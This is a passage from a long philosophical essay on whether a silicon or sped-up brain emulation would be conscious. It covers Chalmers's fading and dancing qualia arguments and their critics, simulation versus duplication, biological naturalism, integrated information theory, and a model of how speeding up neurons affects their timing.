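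2. Consider the systems in which chips have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten steps that are each too small to notice cannot lead from red to blue, so at least two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences.
3. Build the silicon circuit that separates these two systems, and install it as a backup in the head of the one that lacks it. Add a switch that puts either the backup or the original neurons in control.
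4. Flipping the switch changes the subject's experience, say from red to blue, because the subject now works in the same way and with the same materials as the other system.
5. The subject notices nothing, because both circuits have the same effects on the rest of the brain.
6. A rational person who is looking carefully at an apple would notice if it went from red to blue.
7. So the assumption was false, and the isomorph sees red.

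If someone flipped the switch repeatedly, the colours would "dance" without the subject ever remarking on it. Chalmers limits the replaced part to about a tenth of the brain because a switch that changed half of it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. The argument does not rule out tiny differences, such as a slightly darker red, or differences at the edge of vision where the subject is not attending. Chalmers thinks it would be odd if only those differences were possible.

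He also warns against accepting dancing qualia. The molecules in living neurons change constantly while the cells keep doing the same jobs. If experience depended on the material as well as the job, our own experience of colour might be changing all the time without our noticing.

In 1995 Chalmers found the dancing argument more convincing than the fading argument, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the latter.

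### Should we trust the half-silicon subject?

Both arguments rely on introspection, the ability to tell what one is experiencing. In 2019 the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a practical test that also relies on it, called the Chip Test. Surgeons would replace a patient's brain with chips a little at a time, and the patient would check at each stage whether any experience was missing. If the patient noticed no loss by the end, that would be good evidence that the chips support consciousness.

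Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that this test should not convince people who are unsure whether silicon can support consciousness. These people already refuse to take the all-silicon patient's word that she is conscious, so they should also doubt the word of a patient with a few neurons left, who is almost the same. Claiming that introspection is never wrong does not help, because a sceptic can then ask whether the half-silicon patient is introspecting at all or producing the same words in some other way.

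They illustrate the problem with a deliberately crude model. Suppose one region of the brain handles introspection by sending queries to other regions. Surgeons then replace the region that normally produces the feeling of thirst with a chip. The chip sends exactly the signals that the neurons would have sent, so the introspecting region receives the usual answer to its query. The patient sincerely concludes that she feels thirsty, whether or not any feeling of thirst remains.

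Schwitzgebel (2024) makes the same objection to Chalmers in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. We trust a person with an ordinary brain, and the sceptic distrusts Robot. We could extend the trust forward along the series or the distrust backward, and Chalmers has not shown which is right for the systems in the middle.

Chalmers has a partial reply. He assumes that Joe's experience is faint, rather than using Joe's reports as evidence that it is vivid, and then finds it implausible that a conscious being who is thinking clearly could be so badly mistaken. He can allow that Robot is wrong about everything, because Robot would then have no experience, and so no conscious being would be making a mistake. The fading argument therefore depends on its premise 6, the claim that healthy conscious minds do not make such mistakes.

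But all the evidence for that claim comes from people without chips in their brains. Discussing the dancing argument, Schwitzgebel compares the subject with the switch to someone looking at a red tree through a device that turns the light green. We would expect that person to get the colour wrong, however good their eyesight. If Joe's experience has faded, his mistake has a similar explanation, because the chips still send the signals that normally go with vivid experience. Chalmers insists that nothing is wrong with Joe, because Joe functions exactly as a healthy person does. According to Mogensen, Block objected in 2023 that this begs the question. If the chips carry no experience, Joe's way of judging his experience has gone badly wrong, and we could reasonably call that a malfunction even though his functional organisation is intact.

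This objection does a lot of damage to the argument as a way of converting sceptics. Someone who already thinks that experience depends on living cells can accept Joe's mistake and even explain it. Someone with no fixed view still has a reason to side with Chalmers, because it is simpler to treat the person, Joe and Robot alike, as Schwitzgebel acknowledges. (Schwitzgebel is sympathetic to the conclusion, but for different reasons.)

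### Could Joe be a borderline case?

Mogensen tries to resist the fading argument without giving up Chalmers's claim about introspection. He questions premise 3, that experience must either disappear in a single step or fade.

Suppose that having a particular experience is the same thing as having a particular pattern of brain activity. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Nobody can say exactly how much silicon a brain can contain before it stops being a brain. Somewhere in the middle, then, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the vivid experience of the game. But he definitely does not have a dim one, because that would be a different pattern, and the pattern has not changed. So Joe is a borderline case of a conscious being, rather than a conscious being who mistakes dim experiences for bright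 ones.

Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it becomes unclear whether a bronze of Aristotle is still there, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. On this view, no single swap takes Joe from definitely having the experience to definitely lacking it.

Some philosophers hold that every vague word has an exact boundary that we cannot discover. They would have to say that one swap ends the experience. Mogensen thinks even this is less absurd than Chalmers makes it sound. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes are just as bright until there is no sentence left to read. Experience might end in the same way, with its content unchanged until the physical process is too degraded to carry any.

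Chalmers could reply that consciousness has no borderline cases, since there is either something it is like to be Joe or there isn't. Many philosophers share that intuition. But consciousness presumably evolved in small steps from single-celled ancestors, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. Mogensen adds that "brain activity" clearly has borderline cases, so insisting that consciousness has none comes close to assuming that it is not a kind of brain activity.

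Mogensen also has to assume that no part of the brain's activity is conscious by itself, which is harder to accept. On this view, which he calls neural holism, sight and hearing are conscious only as parts of one overall pattern. Suppose the surgeons start by replacing all the neurons that handle vision and no others. If consciousness is brain activity, it seems natural to say that Joe is now blind but can still hear the crowd. He would then be definitely conscious and badly wrong about what he sees, and Mogensen needs neural holism to avoid this kind of case. But neural holism has the strange consequence that replacing the visual neurons could put Joe's hearing in doubt, even though every neuron that handles sound is still there.

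Chalmers cannot easily object, because he accepts a similar holism about experience itself, with some caveats. One of the main reasons for rejecting holism would not help him either. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that local activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience by itself, even if the person cannot report it. If Lamme is right, introspection can fail to match experience even in healthy people, which undermines premise 6. Only someone who rejects holism for other reasons can safely use the fading argument.

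Mogensen said in a 2024 working paper of the same title that he was confident about the vagueness but wavered on the holism. Defenders of a biological view can use his argument to resist the neuron-replacement argument, though doing so has drawbacks, and it provides no positive reason to think that Robot is unconscious.

### A change that nobody experiences

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, argue that Chalmers wrongly treats a change in experience as a change that the subject experiences. They call the subject CarboBob when his own visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon copy is. On the assumption that Chalmers wants to refute, CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. When the switch flips, a system that sees red is replaced by one that sees blue, but it does not follow that either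 of them experiences the difference.

To notice the change, SiliBob would have to compare the blue apple with a memory of a red one. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that he has no such memory, because remembering a colour reactivates some of the machinery that we use to see it. SiliBob's machinery is now silicon, so he remembers the apple as blue, and as far as he can tell its colour never changed.

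They support this with a more drastic version of the case. Here the switch destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a copy in the other material. SiliBob would then be exactly as he would have been if CarboBob had never existed, so we should not expect him to detect a difference between CarboBob's experience and his own.

Chalmers can set the whole-brain version aside, because he kept the switched part small to avoid creating a new person. The argument from memory is harder to answer, but it depends on where colour memories come from. If neurons outside the switched circuit contribute to what it is like to remember red, Bob should have something to compare the blue apple with. Even if they don't, Bob is completely wrong about what he was experiencing a second ago, although he was paying full attention. The objection explains why he would not notice, but his mistake is still rather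 like the ones Chalmers finds incredible. The objection also doesn't affect the fading argument, because Joe is wrong about his present experience and doesn't need to compare it with anything.

Aides has the opposite worry, that Bob might notice something. If neurons are noisy, two circuits that start out the same could soon drift into different states. Switching rapidly between them could then send the rest of the brain a signal that neither would have produced alone, much as cutting between two slightly different videos can produce a third that looks wrong. But switching between two noisy circuits that are both made of neurons could have the same effect, so Bob noticing a mismatch wouldn't tell us whether silicon changes experience.

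### Does the perfect chip assume the answer?

A common objection is that both thought experiments assume, without argument, a chip that does everything a neuron does. Chalmers replies that if no such chip is possible, there are no silicon isomorphs, and his principle does not apply to silicon. This reply protects the principle but makes it less useful for judging real machines. Schneider thinks chips will clearly differ from neurons at a fine enough scale. Mogensen cites work by Cao (2022) on how hard it would be to make silicon parts and living neurons interact properly. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has examined what a perfect substitute neuron would require.

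Chalmers worries less about merely practical obstacles, such as a lack of room in the skull. He says that some pairs of systems would still allow gradual replacement, and that it would be arbitrary if the principle held only for them.

Calling the chip "perfect" means only that it gives the same outputs as the neuron for the same inputs. It doesn't assume that the chip can support experience, as critics might also object. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living cells can accept that such a chip is possible and deny that it contributes anything to experience. Chalmers starts from that denial and tries to show that it leads to absurd results. His argument risks begging the question later, when he counts Joe as healthy because Joe functions normally.

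### A chip must keep pace with its neighbours

Even if every objection failed, replacing neurons one by one would not produce the fast copy in the running example. Timing is part of what a neuron contributes to the brain, because incoming signals have more effect on a cell when they arrive close together. Suppose a chip did a millisecond's work in a microsecond and sent out the result at once. Its signals would reach the living neurons too early, and some would fire at the wrong time or not at all. To leave the rest of the brain undisturbed, the chip would have to wait the other 999 microseconds before sending its result.

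Every chip has to wait in this way, so once the last neuron is replaced, Robot runs at s = 1. Its builders could then remove all the delays at the same time and run it at s = 1,000. But removing the delays is a different kind of change from replacing neurons, and we can't infer from the story of Joe how it would affect experience.

Chalmers notes that we cannot put a circuit from a much faster system into a brain and expect everything to work normally. We could slow the fast system down before the switch, but this would test only the slowed version. The dancing qualia argument therefore leaves open whether a change of speed alters experience. Chalmers finds the possibility that it does arbitrary, since on his view no other change that preserves the organisation alters experience.

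Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, as he states it, covers the fast copy, which has the same organisation as the slow one. But the neuron-by-neuron replacement argument supports the principle only for a copy that runs at the brain's own speed. Extending that support to a copy that runs 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000) requires a separate argument that a uniform speed-up leaves everything that experience depends on unchanged.

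## Does a copy need the brain's own physical processes?

The electronic copy does not share the brain's physical processes, and Searle thought a difference like this could decide whether the copy has a mind at all. In 1980 he argued that only a machine with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains" could think, and that simulating a brain does not by itself give a machine those powers. He did not explain how to tell which machines have them.

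In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, which classes artificial hearts as duplicates, the philosopher Brinz tries to make Searle's talk of causal powers precise. Brinz requires a machine to have only the relevant causal powers, and uses scientific models to identify them. A machine with every causal power of a Chinese speaker's brain would have to be an exact copy, with the speaker's memories and emotions. That requirement would be too strict, because nobody needs those particular memories to understand Chinese.

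### Simulated fires and real ones

According to Brinz, a scientific model consists of mathematics and an interpretation, which specifies what each variable measures and which physical processes make the variables change. One simple model of a forest fire uses a grid of cells, each containing 0 for bare ground, 1 for a tree or 2 for a burning tree. At each step, burning trees turn into bare ground, trees next to a burning tree catch fire, and everything else stays the same. The same numbers could describe an infection spreading through a town. They describe a fire only because of the interpretation, in which 1 means a tree and heat makes the fire spread.

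A system simulates the fire if its measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states. To duplicate the fire, relative to this model, it must meet three conditions:

1. Its measurable properties match the model's mathematical states one to one, with their structure preserved.
2. They are the properties that the model names, so the system has parts that can be unburned, burning or burned.
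3. The processes that the model names, here heat transfer and combustion, drive the changes.

A laptop running the model only simulates a forest fire. In Brinz's simplified description, two capacitors in the laptop's memory represent each cell, and the pattern of charge on them shows whether the cell is empty, a tree or a burning tree. The charges track each step of the fire, but nothing in the laptop burns.

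Some students could instead put candles on a chessboard, light the one in the middle, and follow the model's rules by hand. They would light neighbouring candles and remove burnt ones. The board would then have the right properties, since the candles really burn, but the third condition would fail because the fire spreads only when the students decide to spread it. If they replaced the candles with matches placed so that each burning match lights its neighbours, all three conditions would hold. The matches would then duplicate a forest fire relative to this model, even though no forest is involved.

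The same thing can have very different duplicates, depending on which model of it we use. Brinz counts a metal heart as a duplicate relative to models of fluid flow. A heart that researchers printed from human cells is a duplicate relative to models of anatomy and the immune system, although it cannot pump blood around a body. So we cannot say whether a machine duplicates a brain until we choose a model of the brain, and nobody knows which model includes everything that consciousness depends on.

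### What would a duplicate brain need?

As a worked example, Brinz uses a 2008 model by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman of the mammalian cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with it. The model has a million neurons and half a billion synapses, with two equations for each neuron and four for each synapse, or just over two billion in all. Izhikevich and Edelman simulated it on 60 processors. A duplicate would have to meet at least six criteria:

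1. It has vast numbers of parts with a neuron's voltage, current and capacitance (its capacity to store charge), and others with the measurable properties of synapses.
2. The voltages of the neuron-like parts spike.
3. The movement of ions, or charged atoms, drives its activity.
4. Dopamine and enzymes regulate the synapse-like parts.
5. The synapse-like parts change in strength over both short and long periods.
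6. The parts have the right connections.

Different devices already meet most of these six criteria separately. Some chips work by moving ions, and one group of researchers joined an electronic device to living cells whose dopamine changed the strength of the connection. Brinz says that no existing device comes close to meeting all six, and that other models would probably add more.

The copy in the running example fails the third and fourth criteria because it has no ions or dopamine. Its speed also conflicts with the first. A neuron's voltage *v* changes at the rate

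$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{I_{total}}{C}$$

where $I_{total}$ is the total current and *C* is the capacitance. A part with a neuron's own voltages, currents and capacitance must therefore change at a neuron's own pace. To run at s = 1,000 with the same voltages and capacitance, it would need 1,000 times the current. Brinz allows a duplicate some margin of error, but not one that large. By this standard, nothing could be both a duplicate of a brain and a thousand times faster.

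### Duplicating only the computation

Perhaps the copy needs to duplicate only the brain's computations. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Engineers can build one that uses voltages or one that uses magnetism, and both carry out the same computation. Brinz therefore relaxes the standard. Each variable still needs a measurable property that rises and falls in proportion to it, but the property can be of any kind. Any physical process can drive the changes, as long as the parts interact in the pattern the model requires. A small neural network that two researchers built from wooden levers, strings and pulleys meets this standard.

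The hardware of an ordinary digital computer does not physically match how neurons' activity changes or how they are connected. It typically stores the activity of a simulated neuron as a pattern of charge on 32 capacitors. If the activity rises by half, the pattern changes, but no voltage rises by half. Capacitors representing two connected neurons also affect each other no more directly than those representing two unconnected neurons. Analogue chips come closer, especially if they use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. These chips can store the strength of each synapse as a resistance. Brinz thinks they could duplicate the computations of small neural networks.

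A critic might say that the 32 capacitors do share a property that rises and falls correctly, the number they represent. Brinz replies that the number depends on a convention. With a different code, the same charges would represent a different number, whereas a hot stove is hotter than a cold one on any temperature scale.

Searle argued more broadly in 1992 that something is a computer only relative to somebody's interpretation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a circuit whose output is 5 volts only if both inputs are 5 volts. If 5 volts means 1, the circuit is an AND gate. If 5 volts means 0, the same circuit is an OR gate, which gives 1 when either input is 1. If computation depends on somebody's interpretation, it is hard to see how it could produce experience, which doesn't need anyone else to interpret it.

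Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that the labels depend on an interpreter. But relabelling a circuit does not change which voltages make it switch, or how it would respond if somebody altered one. They argue that if consciousness depends on computation, it must depend on this causal organisation. This argument seems to answer Searle, and it also weakens Brinz's reply about conventions, because a computer's arithmetic circuits work according to one code whatever anyone calls the results. It does not show that a digital computer has the right causal organisation, and Ma and Kanai warn that two systems can give the same outputs while differing greatly inside.

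### Bodies that have to keep themselves alive

We can use Brinz's definitions to determine whether a copy is a duplicate, but not whether consciousness requires a duplicate. Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that a program may lack, though they disagree about which properties matter.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. To keep an organism alive, its cells must constantly burn fuel, replace worn-out parts and keep their chemistry within narrow limits. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Seth thinks the function of consciousness is to regulate a body that could easily fail. Campero and colleagues add that, for Seth, this need for regulation runs through every level of biology, so we cannot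 separate a mind from its substrate the way we can separate a program from a computer.

A brain emulation could have a simulated body with simulated blood sugar. If its blood sugar fell to zero, the emulation might report terrible hunger, but the computer would keep running as long as it had electricity.

A functionalist could reply that engineers might build a robot that must find its own power and repair itself or else shut down for good. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) suggests that we could describe a living individual in terms of information, as something that has a boundary with its surroundings, preserves its organisation over time, and has some independence from immediate outside influences. An artificial system might fit this description without biological tissue. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated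 process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function.

How convincing this is depends on the level at which a system must maintain itself. If only the whole body has to be at risk, the robot qualifies, and so might a living body with an electronic brain. The philosopher Evan Thompson sets a stricter condition by linking consciousness to autopoiesis, the process by which a living system makes and maintains its own parts. A robot with factory-made parts would not qualify, even if it kept itself charged.

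The evidence that self-maintenance matters to consciousness is weak. Every being we know to be conscious is alive, but also has a nervous system and a long evolutionary history, so we can't tell which of these matters. People under deep anaesthesia are still alive and metabolising, so metabolism is not enough for consciousness, though it could still be necessary. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, say that anyone who thinks autopoiesis (self-maintenance) is necessary should specify what it enables a system to do and how that affects conscious processing.

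Godfrey-Smith (2023) puts more weight on nervous systems. He thinks many animals, possibly including flies, have the biological properties important to consciousness, and that an artificial system would need a different kind of hardware to be as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly. Campero and colleagues report that he points to waves of electrical activity and other interactions across the brain that go far beyond signals from one neuron to the next. A copy that reproduced only the neurons' spikes would leave out these waves and interactions.

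Functionalists can reply more easily here. If the waves affect when neurons fire, they are part of the brain's fine-grained organisation, and a good copy must include them. Campero and colleagues describe Godfrey-Smith's position as fine-grained functionalism.

Some theorists would not accept calculating the waves as a substitute for producing them. Johnjoe McFadden holds that the brain's electromagnetic field unites the colour, shape and position of an object in a single experience. A computer could calculate that field and its effects on every neuron, but the field around its chips would look nothing like a brain's. McFadden predicts that conventional computers will never be conscious. But his theory does not require living matter, so a machine that produced the right kind of field might be conscious.

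### Can we separate the brain's computation from its chemistry?

Programmers can usually ignore the physics of a chip, because engineers design chips so that small electrical variations do not affect the results. Milinkovic and Aru (2026) argue that brains have no such separation between computation and physics. In their view, events at the scales of molecules, cells and networks form a single process, which the brain's energy supply helps to shape. For example, a burst of spikes leaves extra sodium inside a neuron. The pumps that remove the sodium use fuel and shift the cell's voltage, which affects how readily the cell fires next.

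If this is right, the brain lacks the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom's case for emulation requires, and a model of neurons and synapses will always leave out something important.

A functionalist can add the sodium, the pumps and the fuel to the model, but the model would then need much more calculation. Klatzmann and Doerig also point out that a biological view can be consistent with computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Both would be true if only living systems could carry out those computations.

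A neuron's voltage also varies continuously, whereas a digital computer stores numbers with limited precision. If the brain is chaotic, tiny rounding errors will grow until the copy and the original are doing different things. Klatzmann and Doerig compare this to the weather, which is chaotic. A computer cannot predict the exact weather a month ahead, but it can capture how hurricanes form, how big they get and how fast they move. Similarly, a copy might soon have different thoughts from the original but still think in the same way. A person's own thoughts would presumably also have been different if a few neurons had fired a moment later.

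Campero and colleagues mention a stronger version of the objection. Mathematicians have found equations that no digital computer can solve but an analogue device could. If consciousness depended on solving such equations, digital consciousness would be impossible. Nobody has shown that brains solve any of them, or that consciousness requires it.

### Could anything but a neuron do a neuron's job?

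In Chalmers's replacement argument, each chip has to respond to every input as the neuron it replaces would. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) argued that this is much harder than it sounds. As Campero and colleagues explain, a neuron is sensitive to many chemicals, and its sensitivity varies across the cell and with what has happened to the cell before. It also releases chemicals and constantly alters its connections. A device that did all of this would be very close to a neuron.

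Chips deep inside a silicon region could avoid some of the difficulty by exchanging digital signals, as they do in Chalmers's story. They would still have to calculate what the missing chemicals would have done. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), argues that the cost of doing so is the real obstacle. She calls a system's abilities "practically medium independent" if a formal description of the system meets two conditions:

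1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything the system has been observed to do.

Today's artificial neural networks meet the first condition but not the second, since they leave out the brain's chemistry and learn at very different rates from animals. A description that included every important molecule might meet the second condition but fail the first. Chirimuuta says that simulating biochemistry takes too much computing power to be feasible even for the circuit behind a single cognitive task.

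Chirimuuta also gives an evolutionary reason to think that the chemistry matters. If you signal with your arm using only two positions, up and down, each signal carries one bit. If you use every angle that an observer can distinguish, each signal can carry far more, but the code now depends on having something that bends like an arm, so you could not easily transfer it to a candle. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have favoured ones that got as much as possible out of their materials. She quotes figures of about 17 watts for a human brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, which is more than 100,000 times as much.

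Another philosopher, Zoe Drayson, accepts that the properties of neural tissue affect how it carries out a computation, but replies that the same computation could run on something else. Chirimuuta doubts that the brain implements a formal system at all. Even if it does, she adds, a copy in another material is of little use if it needs a data centre the size of Asia.

Chirimuuta's argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts that emulation will take few resources, but it is less clear that the copy must reproduce so much chemistry. Evolution had to limit the resources brains use, while engineers can sometimes use more to get the same result. Random noise also limits how many physical details can carry useful signals, as she acknowledges. She says that neuroscientists have not settled how much detail a model can safely omit, and cites an extremely simplified model of the cortex that performed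 surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

Her conclusion is also about what we could build. If she is right, nobody with realistic resources will make the copy in the running example, let alone run it at s = 1,000. That does not mean such a copy would lack experience if somebody did make it.

### Same function, different wiring

Integrated information theory gives a reason to doubt that even a perfect simulation of a brain would be conscious. The theory holds that a system's consciousness depends on the causal structure of its physical parts, and systems that perform the same function can have different causal structures. It assigns every system a quantity, Φ (phi), that measures how far its parts affect one another as a single whole. Φ is zero for a system that divides cleanly into independent parts.

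Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from the theory's proponents. Three small machines each count inputs of 1 and signal when they reach eight. Each machine has three units that can be on or off, giving eight possible states, and all three cycle through these states in the same way. They differ only in how the units are connected. When the researchers analysed them in the same state, one machine had a high Φ, another had a lower one, and the third split into two smaller systems.

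A system in which signals only move forward, with no loops, has a Φ of zero. Such systems can reproduce any relationship between inputs and outputs, so according to the theory, an unconscious machine could in principle behave exactly as a person does.

A brain emulation on an ordinary computer may represent 86 billion neurons with the right connections, but a much smaller number of shared processors do the physical work. They fetch the numbers for some neurons, update them, store the results and move on to others. Chalmers has asked why such a computer could not have a high Φ at the level of the simulated neurons. Campero and colleagues answer that the underlying hardware still mediates every interaction between those neurons, so Φ stays low at every level of description. On this account, the emulation would talk about its headaches just as the original did but feel almost nothing.

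This directly conflicts with Chalmers, who accepts that a clerk making marks on paper could reproduce a brain's organisation and its experience. The three counting machines are less of a problem for him. Their units affect one another in different ways, so the machines don't have the same organisation unit by unit.

Integrated information theory does not rule out a copy made of silicon. A chip with a separate physical part for every neuron, wired in the same loops, could have a causal structure much like the brain's. A functionalist could therefore accept the theory's main point and treat physical wiring as part of the relevant organisation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists five levels of functional description: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the organism, and the organism in its environment. It treats any requirement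 for a particular substrate as a limit on what could realise these levels.

The theory's main weakness is that it is very hard to test. Researchers find out what people experience mostly by asking them or watching what they do, but two systems with completely different values of Φ could give all the same answers.

### Roles and realisers

Ned Block (2026) frames the issue in terms of roles and realisers in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* A role is a pattern of causes and effects, and a realiser is the physical mechanism that produces it. Fragility, for instance, is the role of breaking easily when struck. Its realiser in a wine glass is the way the molecules hold together. A china cup is also fragile, but its molecular structure is different.

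Computational functionalists think that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. Block suggests that the physical mechanisms that carry them out might matter too, so two systems that perform the same computations might differ in experience. He doesn't insist that those mechanisms be biological, though. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him for a podcast, describes him as open to the idea that different chemical reactions could do the same physiological job and still support consciousness.

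The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) replies that a realiser, the physical thing that fills a functional role, has a functional role of its own. The molecules in a glass hold together because of how they affect one another, and we could describe those effects as a more detailed pattern of causes. The same reply works against most biological views. If a property of neurons affects what the brain does, functionalists can add it to their description and ask engineers to build something else with the same effects.

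But each extra detail makes the copy harder to build in another material. A functionalist who adds enough detail could come to agree with Cao that only something very like a neuron can replace one. The two sides would then agree about which machines are conscious and disagree only about why.

The reply also fails if the realiser matters to experience without changing how the system processes information. Klatzmann and Doerig call this view Type A biological naturalism, and argue that no experiment could support it. As in the Chip Test, a patient with a perfect chip would report the same experiences whether or not those experiences had disappeared. The problem already arises in a simpler form with a blind patient who reported seeing simple images after researchers implanted electrodes in the visual cortex. A supporter of Type A would have to wonder whether the patient really saw anything.

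Klatzmann and Doerig accept that Type A could still be true. The patient's reports cannot show that the chip does support experience either. So their argument gives scientists a reason to work on other ideas but does not refute Type A.

Type B biological naturalists say biology matters because of what it enables a brain to do. Their views are testable, but they have to show both that a feature is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig say nobody has yet done both. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to how a neuron's branches combine their inputs, but have not ruled out that a machine could combine inputs in the same way.

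### Which copies would these views rule out?

In the running example, each neuron's electronic counterpart could be an entry in a computer's memory, which shared processors update along with billions of others, or a separate physical circuit with real connections to its neighbours. Several of the objections apply only to the computer version.

Integrated information theory is one of them. Another is the claim that consciousness requires analogue processing. Campero and colleagues say brain-like hardware could still be conscious if that claim is true. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, describes another difference between the two designs. A mind is "enbrained" to the extent that particular pieces of hardware always do the same mental jobs and do them for that mind alone. Human minds are fairly enbrained, unlike programs on ordinary computers. A copy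 with a dedicated circuit for each neuron would be highly enbrained. Shiller does not claim that consciousness requires enbrainment, but he thinks it could affect whether a system has mental states and which ones it has.

Block's and Godfrey-Smith's views could rule out both designs, because circuits that match a brain's connections might still lack its physiology. Neither view clearly rules out a non-living device that shared enough of that physiology. Chirimuuta also mentions new inorganic methods of computing as a possible route to human-like intelligence, though she thinks this would take a dramatic breakthrough.

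Thompson's view comes closest to excluding everything that is not alive. Seth's is less strict. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trends but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes his position as "substrate flexibility", between the view that any material will do and the view that only biology will. Even under a theory that requires life, an artificial organism that made and repaired its own parts might qualify.

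Campero and colleagues rate each objection by how firmly it rules out consciousness in digital computers. In their classification, integrated information theory implies that such consciousness is impossible, while the arguments from Seth, Godfrey-Smith and Cao give practical reasons to think it unlikely. But integrated information theory is also one of the theories most compatible with consciousness in other kinds of machine.

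The strictest position is that only carbon-based systems can be conscious, even if a silicon system does everything they do. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, says that we cannot entirely rule this out, but he argues against it by considering aliens. The observable universe is so large that sophisticated creatures have plausibly evolved in many different materials. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if we were among the few that were conscious when the others behaved in equally complex ways. This is a good reason to doubt that carbon is special. But the aliens would also be alive and have evolved, so the argument gives much weaker support for consciousness in a machine that is not alive and did not evolve.

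## Does running faster change what the copy does?

The copy differs from the original in speed as well as material. The running example assumes that speeding up every part of a brain equally preserves its functional organisation. This is easy to prove for a simple model neuron, and the proof also shows what goes wrong if some part of the system doesn't speed up with the rest.

### One neuron at two speeds

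The fly model used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and one of these is enough to start with. Write *v* for its voltage, measured from the resting level. Then

$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = -v + D(t)$$

The drive *D(t)* is the voltage that the incoming signals would eventually produce if they stayed constant, and the time constant τ sets how quickly *v* approaches it. When *v* reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires, drops back to its resting level and ignores all input for a refractory period *r*. Under a constant drive it fires at intervals of

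$$T = r + \tau \ln\frac{D}{D-\theta}$$

A model neuron with a time constant of 20 ms, a drive of 20 mV, a threshold 15 mV above rest and a refractory period of 2 ms fires every 2 + 20 ln 4 = 29.7 ms, or about 34 times a second. In a copy at s = 1,000, the time constant and refractory period are divided by 1,000 and the voltages stay the same, so the neuron fires every 29.7 microseconds.

Real input varies from moment to moment, but the result still holds. Define *u(t) = v(st)*, a voltage that runs through the same values as the original's, *s* times as fast. Differentiating gives

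$$\frac{\tau}{s}\frac{du}{dt} = -u + D(st)$$

This equation describes a neuron whose time constant is τ/*s* and whose input is the original's input compressed into 1/*s* of the time. When the original fires at time *t*, the fast neuron fires at *t/s*.

In a network, most of a neuron's input comes from other neurons. If a spike leaves one cell at time *t* and takes *d* to reach the next, it arrives at *t + d*. In a copy running *s* times faster, it leaves at *t/s*, and if the delay is *d/s*, it arrives at *(t + d)/s*. Every neuron therefore receives its usual input and passes on its usual output, both compressed in time. The same holds for more detailed models, as long as every rate in the equations goes up by the same factor.

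In software, that happens automatically. The program keeps a simulated clock and measures every delay and time constant in the model against it. If the computer simulates a millisecond in a microsecond, s = 1,000 for everything in the model. If a message between two processors is late, the program can wait for it, which slows the whole simulation but doesn't disturb the timing inside it. A physical circuit has no such clock, and each part runs at its own pace, so engineers have to speed up every part.

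### When one part lags behind

Suppose they speed up everything by a factor of 1,000 but miss one connection, whose delay stays at 10 ms. In the brain, that delay is about a third of the interval between two of our neuron's spikes, but in the copy the neuron spikes about 336 times during the same delay.

How much this matters depends on what the connection does. Suppose it carries feedback: 10 ms after each spike, an inhibitory signal returns and lowers the neuron's voltage by 5 mV. In the brain, this lengthens the interval between spikes from 29.7 to 36.1 ms. In the copy, the neuron fires another 336 times at its uninhibited rate before the first inhibitory signal arrives, so the rest of the network would receive a different pattern of activity.

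Learning would suffer too. Many synapses grow stronger if the sending cell fires shortly before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires shortly after. If the copy's synapses kept a 20 ms window for this comparison, more than 670 spikes from our neuron would fall inside it, so the order of any one pair of spikes would mean very little.

Engineers are most likely to miss the slow processes, because a test lasting a few seconds would not reveal them. Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)*, a summary of a 2025 workshop talk, stresses that processes beyond the neurons' electrical activity operate over anything from milliseconds to years. These processes include lasting changes in synapses and the action of hormones and of neuromodulators such as dopamine. If a hormone peaks 20 minutes after a fright, it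 has to peak after 1.2 seconds in a copy running 1,000 times faster. If it still took 20 minutes, the copy would go through about two weeks of neural activity first.

So a copy can run at any speed without changing its pattern of activity, provided that the relative timing of everything inside it stays the same. (A uniform speed-up isn't even strictly necessary. A program that paused for an hour and then resumed would go through the same states in the same order, because everything in it had paused together.)

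### Chips that outrun biology

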